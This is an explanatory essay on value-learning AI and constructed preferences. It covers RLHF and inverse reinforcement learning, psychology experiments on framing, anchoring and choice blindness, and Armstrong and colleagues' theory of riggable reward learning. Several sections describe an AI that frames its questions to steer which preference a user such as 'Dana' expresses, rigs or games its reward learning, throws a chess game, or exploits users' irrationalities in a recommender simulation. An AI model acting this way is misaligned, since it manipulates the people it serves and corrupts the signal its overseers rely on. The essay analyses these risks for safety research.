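# Constructed preferences and the power of value-learning AI to select which preferences it satisfies

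## Value learners and constructed preferences

A value learner is an AI system that infers what people want from their choices or their answers to questions, and then acts on what it has inferred. Its model of what a person wants is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a score, and the system looks for the actions that score highest. Learning this rule from people is useful because they are bad at writing it themselves. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum-cleaning robot that earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot's best strategy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again.

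People often have no settled preference for a value learner to find. Instead, they form one when asked, and the wording and method of asking influence which one they form. Psychologists call this preference construction. A value learner that controls how it asks therefore has some power over which preference it then satisfies.

### How value learners work

The dominant form of value learning is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) set out its modern version, which has three steps. First, people look at two samples of the system's behaviour and mark the one they prefer. In the paper, contractors compared video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and took three to five seconds per pair on average.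 Second, a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements by giving each sample a score. Third, the reward model scores the system's new attempts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, adjusts the system towards higher scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a task for which the researchers saw no clear way to write a reward function by hand.

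Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied these steps to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors, who first wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked different outputs for the same prompt. The contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model had learned the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the contractors and the researchers, rather than human values more broadly. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it beside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and says it mainly trains models on style and on preferences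 that are hard to quantify.

To get from comparisons to scores, RLHF needs a preference model, meaning an assumption about how the things a person wants turn into the choices that person expresses. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

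The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to chess, where the gap in Elo points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. During training, the algorithm computes the probability of each recorded choice under the current scores, then adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. (Formally, it minimises the average of −log P(chosen over rejected).) On this model, someone who picks A on some days and B on others has one fixed pair of scores and some random error. Lambert describes the scores as latent strengths and the choices as a noisy reflection of them.

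Inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want from their behaviour, without needing to ask them. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) addresses the inverse problem of recovering the reward function from behaviour assumed to be optimal. A program that watched someone make coffee every morning might infer that they want coffee. However, many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every outcome an equal score fits any behaviour. Later versions allow for mistakes. In the most common of them, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected value), where β runs from zero for random choice to infinity for perfect choice (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). With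 two options and β equal to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define an assistance game as one in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function, so both gain when the human teaches the robot. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Making two paperclips would be the best move in isolation, but the robot could infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, worth 46.8, when 50 of each would be worth 50. Making one of each teaches the robot more. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled the idea up to an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft, where there are more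 than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant than without it. Laidlaw and colleagues also see a safety advantage over RLHF, because a system trained on approval can gain by fooling the people who give it, whereas the assistant's reward depends on the true reward function.

### The assumption behind them

That last argument requires a true reward, and so do the other methods. Each assumes that a preference exists and that it does not depend on how the learner looks for it. In assistance games this assumption is part of the definition, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the reward parameters as "static" and a random draw fixes them before the first move. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a reward function produced the behaviour, and RLHF assumes that the latent score exists. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*,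 Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions behind RLHF: every annotator (a person who compares or rates outputs for training) has a preference about the outputs, the task captures that preference, and averaging over annotators who disagree recovers the true signal. Critics have mostly attacked the averaging, but preference construction also gives reason to doubt that the annotator had a preference before the task began.

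*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) is the classic statement of the doubt. It explains that theories of rational choice require a person's ordering of options to stay the same however the options are described (description invariance) and however the preferences are elicited (procedure invariance). A pan balance and a sliding scale will agree on which of two objects is heavier, but preferences often lack this consistency. People will choose one gamble over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Slovic illustrates the problem with a joke about three baseball umpires, borrowed from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". An error term can account for mistakes in reporting an existing preference, but neither Bradley–Terry nor the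 standard form of inverse reinforcement learning can represent a preference created by the process of eliciting it.

How much this matters depends on the task. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the usual assumption is a reasonable approximation when annotators agree on what they are judging, hold stable views about it and use an interface that does not distort their answers. These conditions probably hold when annotators compare a plainly good answer with a plainly bad one, but may well not hold when they judge political neutrality or emotional support. Ghafouri and colleagues also see much merit in the obvious defence of Bradley–Terry, that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, which a system may as well learn. But they object that the formula treats variation the same way when it merely reflects surface wording or the order of presentation. Constructed preferences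 also need not be arbitrary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people build preferences out of reasons and values, and these may be steadier than the preferences they produce.

The disagreement matters in practice once a system picks its own questions. The system that Christiano and colleagues built already did this in a limited way, by comparing several reward models' predictions on many pairs of clips and sending people the pairs on which the predictions varied most. A well-chosen question just helps the learner find a preference sooner if the preference already exists, but if people form it while answering, the choice of question also affects what the learner finds, and a learner could in principle choose its questions for that effect.

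### Dana's pension

In a hypothetical case, Dana has a new job with a pension plan and can save 0%, 3% or 10% of her pay. A savings assistant must learn what she wants and set her contribution to match. It can open the conversation in two ways.

| Opening question | Dana's ranking, best first | Contribution the assistant sets |
|---|---|---|
| What can you spare? | 3%, 10%, 0% | 3% |
| What do you want to live on at 70? | 10%, 3%, 0% | 10% |

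Both conversations offer the same three options. They differ only in their frame, which is a feature of how a choice is presented that doesn't change the options. Suppose Dana answers sincerely each time and has no further ranking that would overrule the two in the table. Whichever question the assistant opens with, it then gives her what she said she wanted. On pay of $4,000 a month, the opening question changes her pension contribution by $280 a month.

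The assistant can only select among preferences that Dana might express. She puts 0% last under both questions, so neither question will lead her to choose 0%.

Asking both questions and fitting a Bradley–Terry model does not remove the problem. Suppose the assistant asks Dana to choose between 3% and 10% many times, using each frame half the time. She picks 3% in half of her answers, so the fitted scores are equal and she looks indifferent, though she is not indifferent under either question. If nine questions in ten are instead about what she can spare, the fitted gap in favour of 3% becomes ln 9, or about 2.2, and she appears to have a clear preference, even though only the assistant's mix of questions has changed.

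### Selecting, changing and misreading

Suppose the assistant has set Dana's contribution at 3%. It could have got there by selection, by changing her, or by mistake.

The table shows a case of selection, in which the assistant asks Dana what she can spare and acts on her answer. Dana herself hasn't changed, and if somebody asks her tomorrow about life at 70, she will still put 10% first. Human designers can influence people's answers too. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes training people, and designing the questions and interfaces they see, so that their answers better fit the preference model the learning algorithm assumes.

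The assistant could also change Dana's preferences lastingly. For example, a year of messages about enjoying her money while she is young might lead her to rank 3% first whichever question she hears, even after she has deleted the app. This is an induced preference shift. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) write θₜ for a person's preferences at time t, aₜ for the system's action, and mₜ for the way the system presents information, frames options or asks for input. The person's next preferences, θₜ₊₁, depend on all of these. In their model, designers and institutions set mₜ, but a value learner that words its own questions controls part of mₜ as well as aₜ.

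A learner misreads someone when it gets a fact about their preferences wrong. Suppose Dana wants 10% whichever question she is asked, but her employer enrolled her at 3% and she could not understand the form for changing it. A learner that treats her behaviour as optimal wrongly infers that she wants 3%. A better model of human error could in principle correct this, but in practice that is hard. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that favouring simpler models of human decisions is not enough to rule out even the hypothesis that people act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible.

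In both selection and lasting change, the system can fully satisfy the preference Dana expresses after having helped determine what that preference was, so comparing its actions with her answers will not reveal a problem.

Asking Dana both questions again some months later is a rough test of which case applies. After selection, her two rankings still differ as before. After a lasting change, at least one ranking is different and stays that way. If the assistant misread her, the rankings agree with each other and have been steady all along, but they do not match what the assistant recorded. The test does not always settle which case applies. Someone might insist that one of Dana's two answers is her real preference and the other a slip, in which case acting on the slip is a misreading after all. Selection can also turn into change. Kanwal and Tran point to research in which people came to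 value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If the assistant asks Dana every January what she can spare, and sets 3% every time, she may come to prefer 3% whichever question she is asked.

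## How people build preferences while answering

Dana is hypothetical, but psychologists have produced similar changes of preference in experiments since around 1970. They keep the options the same, change one thing about how they ask, and compare the answers. They might change whether people choose an option or name a price, whether the wording mentions gains or losses, which number people see first, or what people will get if they do nothing.

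### Choosing and pricing

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets and then, about an hour later, to put a price on each bet. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average, the two were worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. To price a bet, the students imagined they owned a ticket to play it and named the lowest sum they would sell it for.

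The students chose the safer bet about half the time. But 127 of them (73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. They rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they later reversed them, so they had not been indifferent between the bets.

Random errors could not explain why students chose the safer bet but priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried to fit a model in which each person has one preference and sometimes misreports it, but the closest version required the two combinations to be equally common. The Bradley–Terry model also combines fixed scores with random error, so it would have the same problem if a system pooled people's choices with their prices.

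Lichtenstein and Slovic explain the reversals by suggesting that the two tasks involve different mental steps. Someone naming a price starts with the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, so people can compare them feature by feature. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but not choices, and the difference in possible losses affected choices but not prices. Reversals were less common in this experiment, in which students named the most they would pay for a bet rather than the least they would accept.

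The reversals persisted when people played for real money. In a third experiment, 14 students received careful individual instructions, made every decision three times and then played the bets on a roulette wheel for cash. Six reversed on every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet, and five reversed on some of those pairs. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student, who had chosen a 35/36 chance of 400 points over an 11/36 chance of 1,600 points three times in a row. He finally priced the first bet at 400 points and the second at 550. Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the second bet for 550, swapping it for the first, which he prefers, and buying that one back for 400. He would end up with neither bet and 150 fewer points, and the same trades could be repeated.

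The experimenter interviewed all 11 students whose preferences had reversed and pressed them to be consistent. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing how someone could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, so gambling experience does not prevent reversals either.

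### Gains and losses

Wording can change the answer even when the task stays the same. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes to combat it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the first programme.

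Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to how people value gains and losses. People judge outcomes against a reference point, and each further life or dollar matters less to them than the one before. Saving 600 people does not seem three times as good as saving 200, so the certain option looks better than the gamble. Likewise, 600 deaths do not seem one and a half times as bad as 400, so the gamble looks better when the options are described in terms of deaths.

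Each student saw only one version, so the experiment shows a difference between groups rather than individuals changing their minds. The effect also tends to be smaller than in this case. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments on moral judgements, with 49,564 participants, and found that switching between positive and negative wording moved the average judgement by half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. There were signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour results that show an effect, so the true figure may be lower. On Tversky and Kahneman's account, the questioner also has only partial control, because how someone sees a decision depends on their own norms and habits as well as on the wording.

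### Anchors

An irrelevant number can affect how much people say they would pay for a product. For *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. A random draw could make either answer binding, so they had a reason to be honest. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

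Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They knew which was worth more to them but seemed not to know how much either was worth. Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because the overall level of people's valuations is arbitrary but the differences between those valuations make sense.

To rule out the possibility that the students just knew too little about the products, Ariely and colleagues had 132 people listen to an unpleasant 30-second screech and then say how much money they would need to hear it again. People who were first asked a hypothetical question about hearing it for 10 cents went on to demand 40 cents on average across noises of different lengths, while those first asked about 50 cents demanded 60. Both groups sensibly asked for more when the noise was longer, and nine rounds of pricing did not bring their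 prices closer together.

The first number people see influences their answers most. In another experiment, people priced three different noises, each after a question that mentioned a sum of money. Half saw the sums in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and the rest saw them in reverse. By the third noise, everyone had seen the same three sums, but those who had started at 90 cents demanded 63 cents and those who had started at 10 cents demanded 45, although the most recent sum should have pulled each group the other way. Ariely and colleagues think that people treat their first answer as a precedent and keep later answers consistent with it. If so, whoever asks the first question on a new subject has more influence than those who ask later.

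### Defaults and the order of reasons

A default is what someone gets by doing nothing. In *Asymmetric Discounting in Intertemporal Choice* (2007), Weber, Johnson and colleagues offered online volunteers a chance to receive an Amazon gift certificate. Half expected $50 that day but could choose a larger certificate in three months. The other half expected $75 in three months but could choose a smaller certificate that day. Both groups were trading money now against money later, but each leaned towards the timing it already expected. Weber and colleagues calculated that a dollar due in a year was worth 34 cents today to the first group and 57 cents to the second.

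Their explanation is query theory, which Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan first developed to explain why sellers ask for more than buyers will pay. It has four steps:

1. People break a decision into smaller questions, which they put to themselves without necessarily noticing. Here these are roughly "Why should I take the certificate now?" and "Why should I wait and get more?"
2. They deal with these questions one at a time, beginning with the one that favours the default.
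3. Answering the first question interferes with the second. When people recall some items from memory, competing items become harder to recall, so they think of fewer reasons for the alternative.
4. They choose according to the balance of the reasons that came to mind.

Weber and colleagues first checked whether people's thoughts followed this order, by asking them to type what they were thinking before they decided. Among people who expected the certificate that day, reasons to take it then came early and made up 39% of their thoughts. Among people who expected to wait, these reasons came later and made up 28%.

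This did not show that the order of thoughts caused the choice, so a second experiment varied the order. Before deciding, 112 new volunteers listed reasons for each option. Some began with reasons for the default, which is the natural order, and others began with reasons for the alternative. The table gives the value today of a dollar due in a year.

| Reasons people listed first | Default: certificate today | Default: certificate in three months |
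|---|---|---|
| For the default | 28 cents | 63 cents |
| For the alternative | 41 cents | 48 cents |

In the second row, the gap is no longer statistically significant, but it did not reverse. Weber and colleagues suggest that people may still have asked themselves the questions in the natural order before they started to type. Hardisty and Weber (2011) found a similar result for both gains and losses in *Asymmetric Discounting of Gains and Losses*.

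With groups this small, a gap that is not significant could still be real. Composto, Duncan and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects*, drew on 27 papers for a better estimate. They found that changing the order of the questions cut the effect of framing on choice from 0.92 to 0.39 standard deviations. The order of reasons thus seems to account for more than half of the effect, and something else must account for the rest. (Johnson and Weber, who helped to develop the theory, are among the paper's four authors.)

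Query theory would also explain Dana's answers about her pension. The question "What can you spare?" makes her think first about rent and groceries, so by the time she considers retirement, she already has several reasons to keep her money. A questioner can produce this effect without saying anything false or hiding any option.

### The reasons people give afterwards

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) gives grounds to doubt that asking people for their reasons can show whether a preference is genuine. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

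Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time, and no more than 26% when those they reported in an interview afterwards are included. They noticed no more switches when the two faces looked less alike, but somewhat more when they had unlimited time to choose. Most explained a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Raters who did not know which photographs had been switched found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of choices participants had actually made.

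Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the switch but were afraid to say so. The effect also extends beyond faces. In *Magic at the marketplace*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) found that supermarket shoppers noticed no more than half of the switches between two jams or two teas.

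Choice blindness means that a fluent, confident explanation is weak evidence of a settled preference. It does not prove that the original preference was constructed. People may have had a good reason for choosing a face and then lost track of which one they chose, and some of their explanations fitted only the face they had originally picked. A mistaken belief about what someone chose can also influence their next choice. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2014), participants who accepted a switched photograph became more likely to choose that face later.

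### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott read this kind of evidence differently. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people do have stable, consistent preferences, but they need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what these are. Answers to an unfamiliar question are then early attempts, and the anomalies should fade as people gain experience.

Some evidence supports Plott. In many experiments, people demand more money to give up an object than they would pay to get it, a gap known as the endowment effect. The economist John List found in 2003 that inexperienced traders of sports memorabilia tended to keep whatever object they had just received, but experienced ones were much more willing to swap it. Part of the gap may not reflect a change of preference. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes experiments by Ray Weaver and Shane Frederick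 in which the gap disappeared when people valued an object at what they took to be its market price. Someone who values a mug at $2 and thinks shops charge $2 names the same price whether buying or selling.

The evidence for price anchoring also looks weaker than it did in 2003. Large replications have reproduced anchoring in factual guesses, such as the height of Mount Everest. But when Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and List repeated the screech experiment in 2014, they found a weaker effect than the original. Replications of default effects have also had mixed results. A well-known effect on organ donation held up in a large replication, but a similar effect on consent to receive health information did not.

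The main disagreement is over how experience affects preferences. If people discover preferences they already had, those who start from different questions should end up in the same place. Ariely and colleagues tested this with auctions, in which 53 students competed in small groups to be paid for listening to the screech. Students who had first considered 10 cents bid 67 cents on average for a minute of noise, and those who had first considered $1 bid $2.11. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group drew closer together, but the 10-cent and $1 groups did not converge, so experience had not removed the effect of the first question. Nine rounds in 25 minutes is very little experience compared with years of trading, though, so Plott could still be right about people who know a market well.

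### How much latitude a questioner has

Ariely and colleagues suggest that, before anyone asks, a person may have a range of acceptable prices rather than a single one, say $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. The person will refuse at $40 and accept at $3, however the seller puts the question. At $25 they could go either way, so an anchor or a default can decide the matter. The width of this range roughly determines how much the questioner can influence the answer.

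The range of answers a person might give is probably wide when they price something for the first time, or weigh things that have no common unit, such as money to spend now and security at 70. It may even include both positive and negative values. In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue that people sometimes do not know whether a familiar experience is pleasant or unpleasant, and so whether they should pay for it or be paid.

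A questioner has very little latitude when people can see that one option is plainly better. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices about money together, and 73% picked a combination that amounted to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% picked the combination with the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, which is better on both counts. When another 86 people saw these two combinations side by side, all of them chose the better one, so the questioner's latitude in the first case came from splitting the decision in two.

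People's comparisons of similar things also seem harder to shift than the numbers they give. After one of the screech experiments, people ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The anchor had changed the price they demanded but had no detectable effect on the ranking. Politics, where many people already have opinions, falls in between. *Real, but Limited*, a meta-analysis of 138 experiments on political framing, found medium-sized effects on attitudes but negligible ones on behaviour. A value learner that learns from what people say may therefore have more power to select which preferences it satisfies than one that learns from what they do.

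Even when people have wide latitude in constructing their preferences, the results need not be arbitrary. In the screech experiments, people asked for more money when the noise was longer. According to query theory, people decide for their own reasons, and the question affects only which of those reasons come to mind. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students gave a sensible reason for choosing the safer bet, saying it was "more sure to produce some points for me". Lichtenstein and Slovic declined to call such people irrational. Following Amos Tversky, they argued that mental shortcuts save effort and may lead to nearly the best available results, as long as the world is not designed to exploit those shortcuts. A value learner that chooses its own questions might be able to exploit them.

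## How a learner can steer its result by choosing the question

A value learner has a reason to exploit people's mental shortcuts only if some of their possible answers would lead to a higher score than others. This can happen when a system acts while it is still learning what to aim for, because its score then depends on what it learns. Designers have usually kept the learning and the acting separate. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses what can go wrong when a system does both at once.

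The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives an everyday example in his Alignment Newsletter. Sandra, a student, has to find out from her teacher when a project is due. If she asks for the deadline, she expects the teacher to say "later this week". So she asks whether the project is due next week or the week after, and the teacher says "next week", which gives her several more days than she expected to get by asking directly.

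### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong and colleagues start from a very broad definition of learning. An agent acts n times and observes something after each action, which produces a history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. A reward-learning process, written ρ, is any rule that turns a complete history into probabilities over reward functions:

P(R | h, ρ)

One such rule is "if the person says they want coffee, be certain that R is the reward function for coffee". The definition even covers an agent that writes down its own reward function and then reads it.

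The agent chooses its actions according to a policy, π. Its observations depend on these actions and on its environment, μ, which includes how people would answer each question. The agent may not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, that gives each possible environment a probability.

A process is riggable if the agent can change the expected result through its choice of policy. To make this precise, Armstrong and colleagues average the reward functions that a history might lead to:

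e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) × R

For example, an agent that gives two reward functions a 50% chance each has an expected reward function that pays half of what each would pay. The process is unriggable if, from any partial history hₘ, the sum

Σₕ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) × e(h)

is the same for every policy π.

Uninfluenceability is a stronger condition, under which the reward function depends only on the environment. There must be a rule, η, that gives each reward function a probability in each environment, such that

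P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

The agent then uses its history only to work out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse is not always true.

In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post about the paper, Armstrong connects unriggability to a rule of probability called conservation of expected evidence. If someone expects tomorrow's evidence to make them more confident on average, they should already be more confident today. A person who looks at a tossed coin obeys this rule, since they expect to become certain of heads half the time and of tails the other half. If they turn the coin to heads before looking, they also become certain, but they knew in advance what they would see.

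Some sensible procedures fail this test. In one of the post's examples, an AI has to learn whether humans prefer cake or death, and can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. It might identify the truthful guard, ask that guard, and accept the answer. But if it becomes almost sure which guard is truthful, expects that guard to say "cake", and finds death easier to provide, it does better by leaving before it is certain or by forcing the guard to say "death". Asking a guard at random and believing the answer passes the test, even though the guard may be the liar, because the test concerns how a system learns and not whether it learns the right thing.

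### The mother and the father

The paper's main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Armstrong and colleagues assume that reward comes more easily to bankers, so the child gets a reward of 10 under the banker reward function, R_B, and 1 under the doctor reward function, R_D. Whether the child can rig the result depends on what the child expects the parents to say.

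| What the child believes | Type of learning process |
|---|---|
| The parents agree, and are equally likely to favour either career | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, whatever the other would say | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor" | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either of them simply reveals their shared view.

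If the parents' answers are independent, the child has a 50% chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. The expected reward function is (R_B + R_D)/2 whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes the child certain of R_B, while asking the father makes the child certain of R_D. η would have to assign this environment both R_B and R_D, both with certainty. No rule can do that, so the process is influenceable.

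If the child knows that the parents disagree, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask. The child asks the mother and gets 10 instead of 1. Now suppose that asking her lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than 1. But a child whose goal was already fixed would lose 1 point by asking her instead of the father. It would get 9 instead of 10 under R_B, and 0 instead of 1 under R_D.

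Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent following the best policy for an unriggable process never does it, and that for every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions makes the best policy do it. (The reassignment must turn mixtures of the old functions into the same mixtures of the new ones.) Not every agent with a riggable process sacrifices reward this way. If both careers gave a reward of 10, the child would have no reason to give up reward for the mother's advice, but designers can't count on every goal offering the same reward.

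### Dana's two questions

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss preference construction, but their example applies to Dana's pension if the two questions the assistant could ask her replace the two parents. Asking what she can spare leads the assistant to R₃, which rewards a 3% contribution. Asking what she wants to live on at 70 leads it to R₁₀, which rewards 10%. If the assistant knows how she would answer each question, it is in the position of the child who knows the parents disagree.

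The assistant also needs a reason to favour one answer. Suppose it earns 1 point when it sets the contribution Dana asked for, and her employer's payroll system accepts every request for 3% but rejects a quarter of requests for 10%. Asking what she can spare then earns 1 point on average, and asking about life at 70 earns 0.75. Even if the question about spare money took longer and lost the assistant 0.1 points, it would still ask that question, since 0.9 is more than 0.75. None of these numbers depends on Dana's welfare. If the payroll system rejected requests for 3% instead of 10%, the same assistant would ask about life at 70.

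One of the parents could be wrong about which career suits the child, but neither of Dana's answers is a mistake, so the assistant has no further fact to discover. The process has no η unless somebody adds a rule for choosing between her answers.

Whether the process is riggable also depends on what the assistant knows. If it thinks each answer is equally likely whichever question it asks, the process is unriggable. After talking to thousands of savers, it may learn that people usually choose 3% when asked what they can spare. The process then becomes riggable, even though the assistant's goal and its rule for interpreting answers haven't changed.

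Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a related problem. Their recommender system chose one of 1,000 videos each day and earned a point if the user watched it to the end. How likely the user was to finish depended equally on how well the video matched their preferences and how well it exploited their irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. A system with information about both got users to finish about 77% of its videos, but left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system that always chose the video they would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them better off. A third system started with information about preferences alone, and harmed users more as it learned their irrationalities. The simulation is only suggestive, because Gorman and Armstrong chose the formulas and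 assumed that preferences and irrationalities are clearly distinct, which they are not in Dana's case.

### Throwing a game of chess

Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. By default, its reward function gives a reward of 1 for a white win if it plays white, and for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse which reward function it will get, but not which side it will play. Each reward function has a 50% chance either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward functions and loses on purpose.

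The reversal leaves the average reward function unchanged but breaks the link between the agent's side and its reward. In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey suggested an analogy with medical trials, in which an unriggable process is like a treatment with no effect on average and an uninfluenceable one is like a treatment with no effect on any individual. Shah makes a similar point by adapting his example of Sandra, who might get early deadlines for easy projects and late ones for hard projects without changing the overall mix of deadlines.

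A pension assistant could do something similar across many savers. Half of them might ask for 3% whatever the assistant did, while it steered each person towards whichever answer was easier to process. An audit that looked only at the overall share would find nothing wrong. (If the assistant knew each saver's circumstances before it chose a question, the process would count as riggable, because the definition applies from every partial history.)

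Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial link in the other direction. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behaviour, as long as the set of possible environments is large enough. However, the equivalent process may learn about a very odd goal. For the parents with independent answers, one version uses these reward functions:

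| What the parents would say | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5 R_B − 0.5 R_D |
| One of each | 0.5 R_B + 0.5 R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5 R_D − 0.5 R_B |

Suppose the child asks the mother and hears "banker". The father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the child averages the functions in the top two rows and gets exactly R_B, as before. But if both parents favour banking, the child's supposed goal now includes a penalty for succeeding as a doctor, which neither parent recommended.

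### A counterfactual remedy

Armstrong and colleagues offer a way to make any reward-learning process uninfluenceable, and illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote in the envelope an hour ago, the agent can't influence what the envelope contains. If they tell it to maximise whatever reward function the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own and put that inside. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward function the envelope would have contained in an hour if they had never switched the agent on. The agent could still write its own message, but that wouldn't change its goal.

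Formally, designers choose a default policy, π, and ask what the original process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

The right-hand side depends on the environment and the default policy, but not on what the agent actually does.

They tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares. The agent could walk to the father, one square away, or the mother, two squares away. It could also step onto a square with money, worth 10 under R_B, or one with a stethoscope, worth 1 under R_D. Each step cost 0.1. Until it asked a parent, the ordinary agent gave each reward function a 50% chance. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to go to the mother, so her answer was correct by definition, whether or not the agent asked her. The table compares the two agents after training, with both scored by the mother's answer.

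| What the agent believes | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| The answers are independent | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
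| The parents agree, but on an unknown career | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

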